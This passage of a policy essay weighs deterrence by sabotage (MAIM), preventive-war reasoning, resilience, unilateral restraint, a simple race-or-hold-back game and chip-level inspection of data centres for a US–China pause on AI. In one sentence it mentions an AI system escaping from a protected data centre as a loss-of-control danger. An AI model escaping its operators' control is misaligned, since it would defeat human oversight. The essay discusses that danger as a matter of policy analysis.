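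Even if the target did not back down, it might not start a nuclear war. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones struck several Russian air bases and damaged long-range bombers that are part of Russia's nuclear force, and Russia responded with conventional weapons. Leaders have good reason not to destroy their own country over the loss of one building. But if missiles were in the air, they would have to decide within minutes, without knowing what warheads the missiles carried.

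The case for attacking a rival's superintelligence project depends on how much people expect superintelligence to change. If a state's nuclear weapons would still protect it after a rival had superintelligence, it could live with the rival's success, much as American officials in 1964 concluded that they could live with a Chinese bomb. If superintelligence would make those weapons useless, the state has a strong reason to attack while they still work. But the rival's own nuclear weapons would protect its data centres until it succeeded, so the state would be attacking a rival that could still destroy it, to avoid a helplessness that may never come.

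### Does the threat speed the race up?

Suppose a rival has a 5 per cent chance each month of successfully sabotaging a project. If the project needs two years, it has about a 29 per cent chance of finishing (0.95<sup>24</sup>). If it needs only one year, its chance rises to 54 per cent. A constant threat of sabotage is therefore a reason to hurry, and a hurried project will probably do less testing.

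The threat of attack should depend on how advanced a project is. If a government promised to attack only projects near the line and leave modest ones alone, developers would have a reason to stay below it. That works in theory, but both sides must be able to see the line, and the developer must trust that its rival is staying below it too. Schelling made the general point about threats decades ago. "Stop or I'll shoot" has an effect only if the person who stops can expect not to get shot.

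The nuclear programmes of Iraq and Iran give some support to the fear that threats drive projects into hiding. Large AI projects would be harder to hide because they need so much power and cooling. Their owners could still spread the work over several sites, move it under military guard, or put data centres in cities in the hope that the residents would deter an attack. Putting them in cities would defeat the safeguard meant to limit deaths.

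Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, both limited only by money and physical constraints. This fits badly with the claim that MAIM already describes the world. If the developers feared sabotage enough to change their plans, there should be some sign of it. Perhaps no project has yet come close enough to superintelligence to provoke an attack. But a deterrent that starts to work only in the last months before superintelligence has to work when the prize seems closest and the pressure to gamble is greatest.

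### What leaders believe

Burdette and Demelash, two researchers at RAND, study the same danger in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* without recommending any threat. They set out the variables that push states towards or away from preventive war and examine how these apply to a race for AGI. Their finding is mainly about beliefs. According to a summary in Import AI, the newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, they conclude that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI.

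A simplified calculation shows why belief matters so much. Let b be the probability, in a leader's own mind, that the rival's AGI would bring lasting domination. Let q be the chance that an attack would prevent this, and w the chance that the attack would lead to a catastrophic war. If the leader considers domination and such a war equally bad, attacking looks better than waiting when

b × q > w

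Suppose q is 40 per cent and w is 20 per cent. A leader who puts b at 10 per cent has no reason to attack, because b times q is 4 per cent, which is less than w. A leader who puts b at 80 per cent gets 32 per cent and may well attack, even though the machines are the same in both cases. The threshold for b is 50 per cent, and nobody can at present show whether the true figure is above or below that.

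The other two numbers are also beliefs. If q were only 20 per cent, because the attack would come late or copies would survive, no value of b would justify it. A government that carefully studied how long an attack would be likely to delay its rival might lose interest in attacking. But leaders in a crisis tend to hear from people who have prepared a plan and have usually persuaded themselves that it will work.

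This creates a problem for anyone who wants governments to take AI seriously. Clark points out that telling policymakers how much powerful AI could change may make them more likely to consider an attack, but that leaving them uninformed is also uncomfortable. On balance, informing them early seems safer. A leader who learns late that a rival is about to become much stronger faces a large shift in power with no time to bargain, which Fearon identified as the most dangerous position. But what leaders learn also matters. Executives who promise governments permanent supremacy to win contracts or escape regulation are raising b.

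### Riding out a rival's lead

Two other RAND researchers propose to weaken the belief that coming second in the race to AGI would be fatal. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that an all-out race is dangerous for the United States because it rests on the expectation that whoever gets to AGI first will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. In nuclear strategy, to ride out an attack is to absorb it and still be able to respond. During the Cold War, missiles in submarines made that possible, so neither side had to fire first for fear of losing its weapons. Frelinger and Mueller want to make the American AI industry and what it depends on similarly resilient, so that an enemy would gain less by attacking and the United States could continue its technical progress.

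This is nearly the reverse of MAIM, which keeps the peace by leaving AI projects vulnerable. Supporters of either approach can cite the Cold War, because nuclear stability required both vulnerable cities and well-protected weapons. They disagree about which of these a data centre resembles. If its main use is to help a country recover and defend itself, it resembles a nuclear-armed submarine, and protecting it reassures everyone. But if it may produce something that cancels a rival's deterrent, protecting it would alarm that rival, as a missile shield would.

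Nobody knows which it will be, but resilience does not depend on the rival's cooperation or on accurate spying. It would also help against ordinary cyberattacks and against drones like the ones that disabled the Gulf sites. But it would not remove the danger of losing control of a system. A system that escapes from a well-protected data centre is as dangerous as one that escapes from any other, and a government confident that it could survive anything might take more risks.

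### Showing restraint first

A leading state could also limit itself without waiting for an agreement. It might delay its largest training runs, publish what its systems can do, or let outsiders inspect its data centres, in the hope of reassuring its rival. Rising states accept demilitarised zones for the same reason.

American arms restraint has both failed and succeeded in getting the Soviet Union to reciprocate. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the treaty banning them followed in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then built Biopreparat, a secret biological weapons programme. Some Soviet officials seem never to have believed that the American programme had ended. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from deployment abroad and at sea. Mikhail Gorbachev announced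 similar steps within days, and both countries withdrew thousands of warheads without a treaty or inspectors.

The difference probably lay in what each side wanted. By 1991 the Soviet government was afraid of losing track of its own warheads and welcomed a reason to bring them home. China might respond in kind if its leaders feared losing control of AI more than they feared coming second, or if Chinese developers were racing mainly because Americans were. Stokes's finding that AGI is not yet the guiding aim in China makes this a little more plausible. If Beijing instead saw an opportunity, American restraint would give it the lead. Another drawback is that a rival can't see restraint in research on algorithms.

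*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to examine when rivals would hold back. Cooperation becomes possible once the models include risks that build up over time, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous systems. A much simpler game than Root's shows how. Two states each choose to race or to hold back. If only one races, it gains 10 and the other loses 10. If both race, their gains and losses cancel out on average. Each state that races also adds some risk of a catastrophe in which each would lose 100.

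| Risk added by each racer | One races, the other holds back | Both race | What each state prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | Racer +5, other −15 | −10 each | To race, whatever the other does |
| 15 per cent | Racer −5, other −25 | −30 each | To hold back, whatever the other does |

If neither state races, both get a payoff of zero. At a 5 per cent risk, both race and end up worse off than if they had held back, so they need an agreement that each can enforce. At 15 per cent, each holds back out of self-interest. The threshold is 10 per cent, and leaders' choices again depend on what they believe the risk to be. A warning that persuades them AI is powerful makes an attack more tempting, while one that persuades them AI is hard to control makes racing less tempting.

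### An agreed pace, with inspectors

States that both want to slow AI development need a way to check on each other. The most developed proposal is the AI Futures Project's 2026 plan for an American and Chinese pause in software progress. Both countries would keep building compute, which inspectors could count, and developers would use the pause to make their systems safer.

Verifying this would be harder than counting missiles. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who contributed to RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), had earlier studied why some weapons are easier to control than others. They found that agreements are most difficult when military and civilian versions of a technology look alike and the technology is used throughout the economy, because inspections close enough to catch cheating also reveal other secrets. AI is close to the worst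 case because a data centre training a forbidden model looks the same as one serving a bank, and a foreign inspector who could read everything on its servers would have access to trade secrets.

Inspectors have worked around a milder form of this problem before. Under the 1987 treaty that banned medium-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. They watched the gates and could measure what came out, but they did not roam the factory floor. Inspectors at a data centre might similarly monitor the chips' power use and connections, or use devices built into the chips to record how much computing they do. They could then tell that a large training run had taken place without seeing the model. No such system would catch a small team with a better algorithm.

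Inspections would also make it easier to decide where to draw the line, because expelling inspectors or disconnecting their instruments is a visible act with a definite date. The government may have an innocent explanation, but the other side would have a reason to ask questions and cut off chip supplies long before anyone proposed an air raid.

Politics may be the larger obstacle. In June 2026 Ferguson saw little sign that the United States and China would reach an arms control agreement on AI. Trump and Xi had ordered a channel in May, which is a beginning, but Stokes said in September that the best he expected from their next talks was that both sides would call them constructive.

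Any agreement must also include a response in case somebody breaks it. Yudkowsky proposes an air strike, and defenders of a gentler agreement have no obviously better option if sanctions fail. The AI Futures Project's plan makes the problem worse in one respect, because the chips built during a pause would let a country that broke the agreement get through the final stretch to superintelligence much faster. That would leave less time to confirm the breach and decide on a response than American leaders would have if the current race continued.
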